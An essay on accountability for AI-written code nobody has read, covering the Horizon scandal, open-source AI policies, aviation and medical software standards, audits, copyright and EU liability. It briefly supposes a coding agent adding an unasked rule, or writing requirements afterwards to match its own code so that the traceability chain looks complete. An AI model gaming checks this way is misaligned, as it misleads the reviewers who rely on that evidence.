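People can be responsible for a situation that they no longer control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still to blame for deciding to drink and drive. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends this idea to machines that many people design and use, mainly autonomous weapons. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects its use could have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

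One person has to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody has control. A software company could easily end up in the same position. The engineer who runs the loop knows that its tests never cover refunds, and assumes that the product manager has decided this is acceptable. The product manager approves the release believing that the tests cover everything.

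For a general, the condition would mean knowing things like how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in the particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. It doesn't mention lines of code. A pilot, similarly, has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. The condition seems to require two of the four depths of understanding described earlier, purpose and interface, along with knowledge of the system's limits.

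But the limits are sometimes visible only in the mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got new pictures right. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Anyone who knew only its record would have wrongly expected it to recognize a husky in the snow. Similarly, the owner of the subscription program can't know about the customers it may leave uncharged without knowing the mechanism or having a test that crashes the program at each step. For an image-resizing service, the documentation and a few days of use would probably satisfy the condition.

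To be "in a position to understand" software, an owner needs the skill and the time to find out how the code behaves before it hurts anyone. Having the source code and an agent to explain it should not be enough, because almost any unread code would then pass. The paper's discussion of military commanders also counts against a looser reading, since it denies that an official duty to assess a weapon is enough to show that a commander can do so. Tracing is also meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm.

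Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend human control for activities that put basic rights at stake, such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy. Their argument gives little reason to require it for an online game.

### Answering without understanding

Many people already answer for things they don't fully understand, such as hospital chief executives who can't perform surgery and airline directors who can't repair an engine. Under strict liability, a person or company must also pay for certain harms even if it was not at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this kind of liability requires only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention as well.

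Maximilian Kiener gives a moral version of this view in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He says that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and say that it had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care, and to get a reply. On this view, when a self-driving lorry has an accident, someone is still answerable. The difficulty is that there are too many such people, since the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user may all be answerable.

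Kiener distinguishes answering for a failure from explaining it in detail. If the driver was clearly not at fault, he may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. An owner of unread code could say the same, but Kiener's example stipulates that the driver took care, whereas it is disputed whether someone who runs a program that no one has read has taken enough care. The reply "all the tests passed" will satisfy the victims of some programs and not others.

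Much of strict liability's appeal is that it avoids that dispute. The victim gets paid without having to prove what anyone knew, and the owner has a reason to take sensible precautions. Suppose the owner of a billing program expects to pay £80,000 in compensation over the program's life, and a careful reading would cost £50,000 and halve that sum. Reading would save only £40,000, so the owner leaves the code unread. If the expected compensation were £200,000, reading would save £100,000 and be worth the cost. No regulator has to decide which code people should read, and an owner who finds a cheaper precaution can use it.

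This works only to the extent that owners expect to pay. Customers who lose a few cents don't sue, and many never learn that a program caused their trouble. A small company may go bankrupt before it pays. Contracts often disclaim liability, although product liability law limits this.

Compensation is also not enough on its own, because an insurer could settle every claim against a faulty billing program for years without anyone finding the fault. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must compensate whom overlooks other valuable parts of responsibility, including answerability. Nissenbaum, who favoured strict liability for some software, had the same concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the responsibility gap into four, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility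 (people's readiness to prevent harm). Compensation might encourage that readiness, but it doesn't explain what happened. The hospital's chief executive can get an explanation from the surgeon, whereas the owner of unread code can get one only from a machine unless somebody reads the code.

### What the people subject to software can ask for

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations from the institutions that hold power over them, such as employers and welfare offices, because without them they can't stand up for their own interests. People can plan around rules they know beforehand, and they can point out a mistake if they learn afterwards how an institution applied the rules. In the invented council, a family that knew the rule about moving might put off a move. It could also explain that one of its two recorded moves was really a month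 in hospital.

The family needs to know which rule the council applied and which facts produced the result, not what the source code looks like. Understanding how the program works in general may not be enough to explain a particular decision. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do*, a lecture slide on Weizenbaum's views, says that a person may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. A housing program is usually easier to follow than a chess program, provided that it records what it did in each case and someone at the council can understand the record.

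An auditor hired by the council could run thousands of cases through the program and would probably find more errors than families would, but only the family knows about the month in hospital.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office gave its branch managers almost no means of contesting a computer's figures. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL, in branches across the country. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. In most of these cases, the Post Office was the investigator, alleged victim and prosecutor.

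The Post Office maintained throughout that Horizon was robust. At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who had a shortfall of about £74,000, the prosecution told the jury that she would have been aware of any real computer problem. She went to prison while pregnant. Around the time of her trial, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of balance. According to a note of the meeting, the matter could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

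Horizon processed the great majority of transactions correctly, which made the prosecution's case sound reasonable, but that record was weak evidence about the branches with unexplained losses. The subpostmasters in court were not a random sample of users, because the Post Office had picked them out when their figures didn't match. If a system serves 14,000 branches and creates a false shortfall in one branch in a thousand each month, it produces 14 new suspects a month, even though 99.9% of branches have no trouble. Horizon's actual rate is unknown.

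In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants. He found that the version in use until 2010 had not been remotely robust, and that its replacement still had a significant number of bugs in the years that followed. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. Bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. One of the bugs came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen failed to close, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert or alter transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

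The rules of evidence had made the Post Office's position easier to defend. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine had been working properly unless the defendant could point to some evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, that evidence was mostly in the error records of Fujitsu and the Post Office. When the Post Office sued the subpostmaster Lee Castleton, he represented himself. The judge concluded in 2007 that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects, and the costs bankrupted Castleton.

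Bringing back section 69 would not solve the problem. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective who was familiar with a shop's tills to testify, without an expert, that they had been working properly. Such a witness can say that nothing looked wrong, but nothing looked wrong at most branches with Horizon either. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall and Harold Thimbleby, proposed in 2020 that the party relying on a computer should first disclose its known errors and its record of changes. If a fault seemed possible from these records, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable in the matter at issue.

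Parliament quashed most of the old convictions in a single Act in 2024. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on replacing the presumption. It proposed to exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from the change. Where that boundary falls would matter a good deal for code that nobody has read, because the output of a small program that an agent wrote to add up a till can be used to accuse someone of theft as effectively as the output of a national accounting system.

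Human authorship doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a system. People wrote the Post Office's Horizon software, and some of them knew about its faults. In 1998 an internal review at ICL criticised the code of the part that recorded sales. One function, meant only to reverse a number's sign, did so by subtracting twice the number from itself. The result was correct, so no test of the function would have raised a concern, but the reviewers who read the code doubted that its author understood elementary mathematics. Their warning didn't help the subpostmasters, because the people who knew didn't tell the people who needed to know. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, concluded that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known that the early system was capable of error.

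The subpostmasters eventually won by relying heavily on records that Fujitsu's support engineers had made when they investigated individual faults, and on a former engineer who was willing to testify. This is troubling for unread code, because if the owner's staff had never understood the system, no former engineer could testify about how it worked. An agent might keep fuller records than Fujitsu's engineers did, and would have no career to protect, but a court would still need someone who could question those records.

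### Whether understanding matters for its own sake

Even if a program can't hurt anyone and an agent will always be available to repair and explain it, its programmer might still lose something by not understanding it. Weizenbaum ended his essay by saying that scientists should ask themselves "what shall I be?" rather than "what shall I do?" He also thought that each generation has to learn knowledge afresh, and that it drops some of it and changes the rest in the process. A society that inherited ever-growing systems without learning how they worked might keep the results, but it would no longer be relearning and revising that knowledge.

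The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement, meaning a success that someone owes to their own ability, and that achievements are worth having for their own sake. People can learn from an agent that their program rounds the tax on each item, but they have to grasp for themselves how this produces 27 cents. On this view, a programmer who ships an agent's work without reading it has achieved rather little, even if the program works.

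The other side can accept all this and still ask why people should try to understand code in particular. Even Storey, who cares a great deal about programmers' understanding, treats it as a part of software health that teams need to keep working on a system. Once a program no longer needs programmers to understand it, they could spend an evening on a language or a musical instrument instead of its rounding rules, and either may be more worth understanding. Pritchard's argument also works best for achievements that take some skill or overcome some difficulty, and much business software offers few of those.

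Understanding one's work seems to have some value of its own, and so to give programmers a reason to write the code they care about by hand. But that value doesn't justify demanding that other people do the same. A nurse who has an agent write a program to divide up the dishwashing at home, and never looks at the code, has probably spent the time she saved on something she would rather understand.

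## Where projects, standards and laws already require a human

The nurse with the dishwashing program needs, at most, the agreement of the people who wash up. If she offered the same code to NetBSD, a volunteer-run operating system, she would need written approval from the project's leaders. A manufacturer that built the code into an infusion pump would have to work out how it could hurt a patient. Anyone deciding which code a person should write has to check rules like these first. Some require a person to write the code, and others require someone to review it, understand it or only sign for it.

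### Open-source projects that refuse machine-written code

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change, but a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide which changes from outsiders to accept. *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024), from the Linux version Gentoo, has forbidden contributions made with the help of AI language tools since 14 April 2024. Gentoo's council cited copyright, ethics and quality, and offered to reconsider for a tool that raised none of these concerns. NetBSD has presumed since May 2024 that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning that the project may have no right to distribute it. The programming language Zig's rule is "No LLMs for patches / pull requests", as quoted in Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such policies.

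QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted its ban on AI-generated code in 2025 for a legal reason. Contributors have to sign each change under the Developer's Certificate of Origin, certifying that they created the change and may license it, or that it comes from earlier work with a suitable licence. According to QEMU's *Code provenance*, this requires them to fully understand the copyright status of what they submit, and the law on a model's output is too unsettled for that.

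This objection applies however good the code is. A programmer could explain every line of an agent's patch and still not know that the agent had reproduced some of them from somebody else's program.

In May 2026 the QEMU developer Bonzini (2026, *docs/devel*) proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI-assisted contributions. Contributors could use AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which they would still have to understand and explain. For anything else, they would need a maintainer's agreement first. The proposal keeps AI away from core code because the project couldn't simply remove that code if a copyright problem emerged years later. It is also meant to protect reviewers, who can no longer assume that the person submitting a patch has thought through every line.

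Peter Maydell, replying to Bonzini, accepted most of this but saw a flaw in the exception for maintainers. He argued that a maintainer can reasonably volunteer to do extra reviewing, but that one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive the limit if it exists to protect the whole project from copied code. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer may be able to tell when code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is very unlikely. The full ban was still in place on 12 October 2026, according to Open Source Says No.

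### Projects that accept it if a person answers for it

LLVM, a collection of components for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model generated before they ask anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM adopted this rule in January 2026. The message that introduced it, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, cites a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025 and the time it takes to review them.

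The Linux kernel uses the same certificate of origin as QEMU, but its maintainers drew the opposite conclusion from it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* says that an agent must not sign a change, because only a human can legally certify where the change came from. The person who submits it must review all the generated code. This rule arrived with Linux 7.0, after maintainers agreed at a 2025 summit that a human must be accountable for every patch (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). Contributors must also label changes made with AI help. In July, kernel developer Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the label stop naming the model, because this mostly gave the model's maker free advertising.

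The two projects differ mainly in how much legal risk they accept. Bonzini argues that the risk now looks smaller because projects that accept AI-assisted work have had no serious legal trouble so far. He adds that individual volunteers don't have a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

Other projects have become stricter to save their reviewers' time. The game engine Godot announced a ban on substantial AI-generated code in mid-2026. Newcomers with three or fewer accepted changes also need permission before submitting a new feature, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Godot to ban AI-generated code contributions and tighten contributor policies*. Godot's maintainers had found reviewing AI-generated code demoralising because they no longer felt they were training future contributors. Better models would weaken complaints about quality,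 but they wouldn't solve this problem. They could also worsen the shortage of reviewers by making changes even easier to submit.

RedMonk's *generative ai policy landscape in open source* (2026) compares the policies of about 70 organisations. Bans were first concentrated in operating systems and security-critical code but have since spread to desktop programs and games. RedMonk also found that strict projects often make an exception for documentation because it carries different risks. Maydell was least enthusiastic about this exception in the QEMU proposal. He pointed out that generated code at least has to compile and pass tests, whereas only people can check documentation. Ideally, documentation records what the programmers intended, but a model that writes it from the code can record only what the code does. Projects that make this exception could therefore add to what Storey calls intent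 debt.

These rules apply only to people who contribute to the project. A company can keep a private copy of QEMU and have agents rewrite it, and Gentoo still distributes software that other people developed with AI. Members of the code-hosting site Codeberg went further and voted in July 2026 to stop hosting software that is mostly AI-generated, according to *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026).

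### Aircraft software and a reason for every line

In aviation, the manufacturer has to show why each part of the software is there. The American standards body RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, and aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept it as one way, though not the only one, to show that airborne software is fit for use. The number of objectives the software has to meet depends on what a failure could do, and ranges from 71 for Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to none for Level E, where a failure can't affect safety.

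The central demand is traceability, a recorded chain from what the aircraft needs to the code and the tests. A simplified cabin-pressure alarm might have a chain like this:

1. The aircraft must warn the crew if the cabin loses pressure.
2. The software must sound an alarm within one second of the cabin reaching the pressure found at 10,000 feet.
3. The program must read the sensor ten times a second and sound the alarm after three bad readings in a row.
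4. Certain lines of code count the bad readings.
5. One test supplies three bad readings and expects an alarm, and another supplies two bad readings and a good one and expects silence.

An engineer must be able to follow the chain down from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and up from each piece of code to the requirement it serves. The third step has to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. It also contains a decision that doesn't follow from the second step, under which one bad reading would have been enough to trigger an alarm. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The designers must justify it and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

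At Levels A to C, the team then measures which code ran during the tests. The tests have to come from the requirements, so if some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or nobody asked for that code. In the last case, the team normally has to remove it. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This procedure would probably have caught the fictional council's rule about families who move house. The agent added the rule unasked, so it would have had no matching requirement and no requirements-based test designed to exercise it. The online shop's rounding order would have come up even earlier, when someone had to write down how to calculate the tax and why. But the method depends on people setting the requirements first. If an agent could write them afterwards to match its own code, the chain would look complete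 but prove very little.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, doesn't require a human author. For the most critical software, Level A, someone other than the developer has to carry out many of the checks, but a suitable tool can take that person's place. Engineers can skip checking a code generator's output if they first qualify the generator, which for Level A takes roughly as much rigour as the aircraft software itself. Aircraft already fly with code that qualified generators produced from precise engineering models and that nobody reviewed line by line. It is hard to see how anyone could qualify a general coding agent this way, so a manufacturer that used one would have to verify its output as thoroughly as handwritten code.

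In *Someone still has to sign it*, the software developer Randall says he doesn't work in such a field, but thinks agents could fit if the team produced the chain as part of the work. Reconstructing it afterwards in a spreadsheet would be much harder.

### Medical devices and software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), the international standard for medical device software, contains a procedure for using code that the manufacturer didn't write and may never read. It calls such code "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for the device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate records of its development.

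Suppose an infusion pump uses an open-source database to store the doses it has given. The manufacturer would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Classify the danger.** Class A software can't contribute to an injury, Class B could contribute to a minor one, and Class C to a serious injury or death. A wrong dose could kill, so this part of the pump is Class C.
2. **State what the component must do.** The database must save every dose within a set time, and return the same record after a power cut.
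3. **State what the component needs.** It may require a particular operating system and a minimum amount of memory, and the manufacturer checks that the pump provides them.
4. **Ask how it could hurt someone.** If the database loses a record, a nurse may give the same dose twice.
5. **Check its known faults.** The manufacturer looks through the developers' published bug list for that exact version and assesses the bugs that could lead to the harm in step 4.
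6. **Limit the harm.** The pump could keep a separate running total and refuse to exceed a safe limit even if the database fails. The manufacturer has to test that this works.
7. **Control changes.** The manufacturer records the database's name, maker and version, and assesses the risk again before it installs an update.

Class A software needs much less of this, though the manufacturer still has to record which version of the database it uses. Nobody has to read the database's code at any step, but the manufacturer has to understand what it relies on the database for, what happens if the database fails, and what would stop that failure from affecting a patient.

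A manufacturer can't simply call an agent's new code SOUP. The agent wrote it for the device, and the manufacturer could have kept records of its development, so the code has to go through the ordinary process of requirements, design and testing. Step 5 is also less useful for new code, because it relies on many other users having already found and reported bugs. Randall makes a similar point about comparing agents with compilers. Millions of people run the same compiler, but nobody else will ever run the change an agent made for one company.

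The other steps would work well for unread code outside medicine. The owner of the subscription program could require that every invoice be paid exactly once, and have a small separate program compare the invoices with the bank's records every night. The checking program would find the customers whom a crash had left uncharged, even if nobody understood how the crash had caused the error.

### What a security audit checks

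Most companies make neither aircraft nor medical devices, and for many of them the outside check that matters is a security audit, which large customers often demand before they buy. The two common standards are SOC 2, from the American accountancy profession, and the international ISO 27001. According to Randall, both cover how a company controls its changes, not who wrote the code. The relevant SOC 2 criterion, CC8.1, is a single sentence requiring a company to authorise, design, test, approve and implement changes to meet its objectives. Auditors look at a sample of change requests, approvals and test results, and check the access settings to confirm that whoever made a change couldn't release it alone.

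A company can fail such an audit if its agents all work through one shared account and nobody's name is on the approval. GitHub built its own coding agent to avoid this. The agent can't approve or merge its own work, and the developer who gave it the task can't approve it either. A company that uses other agents has to set up this separation itself, and do so carefully, because as of August 2026 any agent that GitHub allowed to upload code to a project also had permission to merge it.

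A person can approve a whole kind of change in advance. Many companies let a program such as Dependabot, which updates the outside components a project uses, merge its own changes whenever the tests pass. Someone decided once, in a settings file, that these changes were safe enough, and Randall argues that this is the decision to hold someone accountable for. A company could do the same for other narrow kinds of change if it had equally good tests for them.

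Passing an audit is weak evidence that anyone understands the code. Randall admits that a reviewer can approve changes without reading them, and the audit will still pass. Better agents may make this worse. If one change in 20 is wrong, reviewers keep finding mistakes and stay alert, but if one in 500 is, they get used to finding nothing. He also wonders whether approval worked in the past partly because reviewers had written much of the surrounding code.

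### Who owns code that a machine wrote

Of the laws covered here, only copyright depends on who wrote the code. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would register only the human contribution to a work and require applicants to disclose any AI-generated part that is more than trivial. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give a person enough control over the output to be its author. A person can still hold copyright in their own material that remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to it, or in an original selection and arrangement of its parts.

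In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading case, Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his computer system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, holding that American copyright law requires a human author in the first instance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. For most AI-assisted code, the question that matters is how much human contribution is enough. The courts didn't have to decide that, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the picture had none.

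If an agent wrote the shop's tax program from a one-line request, then under United States law probably nobody owns the copyright in it. The shop can still keep the code secret and bind its customers and staff by contract. But if the code gets out, the shop can't use copyright to stop a stranger who had no part in the leak from using it. A company that plans to sell its code, or to sell itself to a buyer who values the code, should record which parts people wrote. Copyright protects only how an author expressed a program, so a rival could write its own tax program even if the shop held the copyright. The lack of copyright matters most for large programs that would be expensive to write again.

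Open-source licences also depend on copyright. The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the program to offer its source code too. The copyright holders can enforce this because copying the program without following the licence infringes their copyright. If someone copies only a part that no human wrote, that part may not be protected by copyright, and the holders may be unable to enforce the licence.

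An engineer doesn't gain copyright in the agent's tax program by learning to explain every line of it, although a colleague who carelessly writes a worse program by hand does gain copyright in that one. Other countries may decide differently. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, although the government has consulted on abolishing that rule.

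Model output that has no copyright of its own can still be unsafe to use, because it may contain somebody else's protected code. Several large AI vendors promise to defend customers against copyright claims, within limits. Randall points out that none of them offers to pay if the code is wrong.

### The EU's new product liability rules

If faulty code injures someone in the European Union, its maker may soon have to pay even if nobody was careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces 1985 rules that left it unclear whether software was a product. It expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

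Directives take effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by the same date. Companies need to check the law in each country where they sell, because some states may be late and the directive leaves them some choices. For instance, a state may make companies pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was on sale.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work, even if it is also used privately. Someone whose family photographs were wiped by an app could therefore have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a shop overcharging by a cent. Nor does it cover discrimination or breaches of privacy, unless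 they cause one of the listed kinds of harm.

Three parts of it matter particularly for unread code:

- **Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely. The company then has to prove otherwise.
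- **Updates.** A company remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. An outer loop that releases a new version every hour creates a new opportunity for such a defect each time.

English courts did nearly the opposite in the Horizon cases. They presumed that the computer was working and left the subpostmasters to find evidence of a fault. Under the directive, a company that doesn't understand its own program may be the one that struggles, because it has to explain to a court why the program wasn't to blame.

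The company can't escape liability by saying that it never read the code. It usually can if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this depends on what anyone could have known rather than what the company knew, so a fault that a careful reader would have found doesn't qualify. The company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the person who was hurt.

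The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it gives volunteers little reason to ban AI-generated code. But a company that builds a volunteer project's code into a commercial product is liable for the defects that code introduces.

### What the rules leave open

Of these rules, only the open-source bans and American copyright law depend on a person having written the code. The others make a person or a company answerable for it, and the safety standards also require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. The rules differ in how much that person or company has to know. LLVM expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their code, while an auditor may accept a named approval. The product liability directive doesn't require the maker to know anything, though a maker that doesn't understand its code could lose money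 in court.

Most of these rules don't apply to a lot of ordinary business software. The online shop isn't contributing its tax code to any project, and the code can't injure anyone or destroy a customer's data. If the shop has a SOC 2 report, someone other than the author has to approve changes, but that person could do so without asking how the program rounds. The tax office will want the right amount regardless of who or what worked it out. None of the rules described here determines whether the shop should have a person write that calculation, or whether anyone on its staff needs to know why three items at 94 cents carry 27 cents of tax.

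## Choosing the code that humans should write

The shop has to decide that for itself, as it does for every other part of its software. Programmers have proposed several criteria, which differ mainly in the risk they address. Some address the damage a fault could do, and others the risk that nobody will be able to change the code in two years.

### How long the code will live

The developer James Phoenix argues in *Which Code Is Allowed to Be Understood by Nobody* (2026) that the deciding factor is how long code will exist, not how risky or complex it is. Before a company knows whether anyone wants its product, its code exists only to test an idea. Suppose a startup has agents build ten prototypes and throws nine away. If each takes a week to understand, studying all ten takes ten weeks, while studying only the one it keeps takes one week, or perhaps three if the agents left its code messy.

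Phoenix prefers this test to asking how much harm a fault could do, which programmers call its blast radius. He says a team has to reassess harm for every change, but can ask once for each part of a system whether anyone will ever have to touch it again, and recheck the answer from time to time. That advantage is smaller than he suggests, because the harm that payment code could do stays much the same from one change to the next, so a team can classify that code by harm once too.

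Lifetime also doesn't account for the damage that code can do while it exists. A short life is a good reason not to worry about whether anyone can maintain the code, but a prototype that stores its first 200 users' passwords can leak them on the day it launches, even if the company plans to delete the prototype soon.

In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) bases the amount of review a change needs on three variables: what happens when the code breaks, how long it will stay in use, and how many people need to understand it. The number of people matters because team members learn how their system works partly by reading each other's changes, while someone working alone has nobody else to teach. Osmani requires only an automatic check and a glance for a configuration change, but tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a human who owns the system for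 a change to payments.

However, the kind of change can mislead people about how much harm it could do. *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026) begins with a web host that accidentally released a configuration change. The change switched on a network that keeps copies of web pages, and data breaches followed.

### How likely a mistake is, and whether anyone would notice

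Birgitta Böckeler, in Thoughtworks' *I still care about the code* (2025), considers the impact of a mistake, its probability, and how likely she is to catch it. She suggests that programmers imagine being on call for the software, and ask themselves when they would be willing to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. Some invented figures for the online shop show how her three factors combine:

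| Code | Chance the agent gets it wrong | Chance nobody notices | Cost if nobody notices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a sales report | 20% | 10% | $50 | $1 |
| Tax rounding | 2% | 75% | $20,000 | $300 |
| Tax rounding, checked against an accountant's worked examples | 2% | 5% | $20,000 | $20 |

The agent is ten times as likely to get the label wrong as the rounding, but a rounding error is far more dangerous. The accountant's examples remove most of that danger without anyone writing the code by hand. A real team won't know these percentages, and an average is a poor guide to the one fault that would close the company. But a team can often tell which of its mistakes would go unnoticed.

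Probability is harder to judge. In *Hand-Roll the Core*, Phoenix expects agents to do best at tasks that are common in their training data, such as database queries, web forms and login systems, and worst at rules that exist in only one company. If he asks for his own approval process, the model tends to produce an average of those it has seen, and the result may run well but have the wrong structure.

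Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro find that agents do better in libraries, which are reusable components with a narrow job, than in whole products. What a customer sees in a product may depend on permissions, billing and features the company has switched on for only some customers, and an agent can easily miss one of these. This fits Phoenix's explanation, but both accounts rest on the experience of a few programmers. Familiar code isn't always correct, since plenty of published login code is insecure.

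### The core and the edges

In Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*, a 2025 talk, the researcher Erik Schluntz recommends giving agents the "leaf nodes" of a system, the parts that nothing else depends on. He says engineers should still deeply understand the trunk and branches because he knows no good way to measure technical debt without reading the code, whereas a chief executive can check an accountant's work by looking at a few key figures. Technical debt is tolerable in a leaf because people are unlikely to build anything on it.

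Schluntz's team had merged a 22,000-line change, much of it written by Claude, into the code Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. Most of the change was in leaf nodes, but people also spent days on the requirements and reviewed the parts that would need extending later. They ran long stress tests and designed the inputs and outputs so that a person could check them easily. Schluntz was confident about security because the system ran entirely offline, a protection that a public website's leaf nodes wouldn't have.

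In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Mario Zechner (2026) advises developers to write by hand anything that defines the system's overall shape, such as its architecture and interfaces. An agent works with only part of a large system at a time, so it tends to duplicate code it hasn't found and add unnecessary abstractions. Zechner also thinks that the effort of writing helps people work out what they want to build. He is happy to delegate a task if the agent doesn't need to understand the whole system, the agent can check its own results, and nobody's life or revenue depends on the code.

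Willison (2026) agrees with Zechner that code can easily grow beyond what its developers can reason about, but he isn't convinced that writing it by hand is the best remedy.

Other writers draw the line between core and edge differently. Doug Belshaw's *You can ask AI to write the code* divides software into layers and notes that people are more cautious about core libraries, partly because millions of other systems may depend on them. Oxide, which makes server computers, tells its engineers to take more care with AI the closer the code is to the system the company ships. Agents are best suited to experimental, auxiliary and throwaway code. However, distance from the product can be a misleading guide to risk. Thompson's altered compiler could put a secret password into all the software a company shipped, even though the compiler itself would never ship to a customer.

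Ronacher looks at the kind of work the agent is doing. His experience with loops suggested that the safest kinds are mechanical translation, as with Bun, and output that nobody intends to keep. An experiment can produce ugly code and still show which of two methods is faster. The danger is that somebody will be tempted to put a successful experiment into the product.

### Finding load-bearing code

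A team can begin looking for its load-bearing code by counting what depends on each module, or separate part of the program. Here are six modules from the shop, with arrows that run from each module to the ones it uses:

```
checkout        refunds        report
  |    \           |            /
  |     \          |           /
  v      '------>  v  <-------'
 tax             orders
  |                |
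  '---> money <----'
```

The `money` module adds and rounds amounts, and `orders` stores what each customer bought. Three modules use `orders` directly, and only two use `money`. But a fault in `money` can spread through `tax` and `orders` to the three modules at the top, so it can affect all five other modules. The useful number is therefore how many modules depend on a given module, directly or through others. It is 5 for `money`, 3 for `orders`, 1 for `tax` and 0 for the rest.

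Ordinary tools can produce this count from the statements in which each file names the code it uses, so nobody has to trust an agent's summary. These statements don't show every dependency. If the shop's accountant has a spreadsheet that reads the order database every night, changing the database's format will break the spreadsheet, even though no module mentions it. So the team also has to check which people and outside programs read its data or call its services. A high count can also exaggerate a module's importance. Two hundred modules may use one that displays dates, but everyone will notice if it shows the wrong year.

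The count also misses code that can do harm without anything depending on it. Five kinds need marking whatever their count:

- **Stored data formats.** An agent can rewrite a program tomorrow, but it can't recover a fact that the program never saved. If `orders` has stored prices for five years without their currency, new code won't supply it. Ronacher wants formats that make a bad record impossible to write, whereas he finds that models tend to accept the bad record and add code to cope with it.
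- **Security boundaries.** These decide who may see or do what. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro point out that teams often document their permission rules poorly, so an agent can write something plausible that gives access to the wrong people.
- **Irreversible actions.** Payments, deletions and emails to customers belong here, because putting back yesterday's code doesn't undo them.
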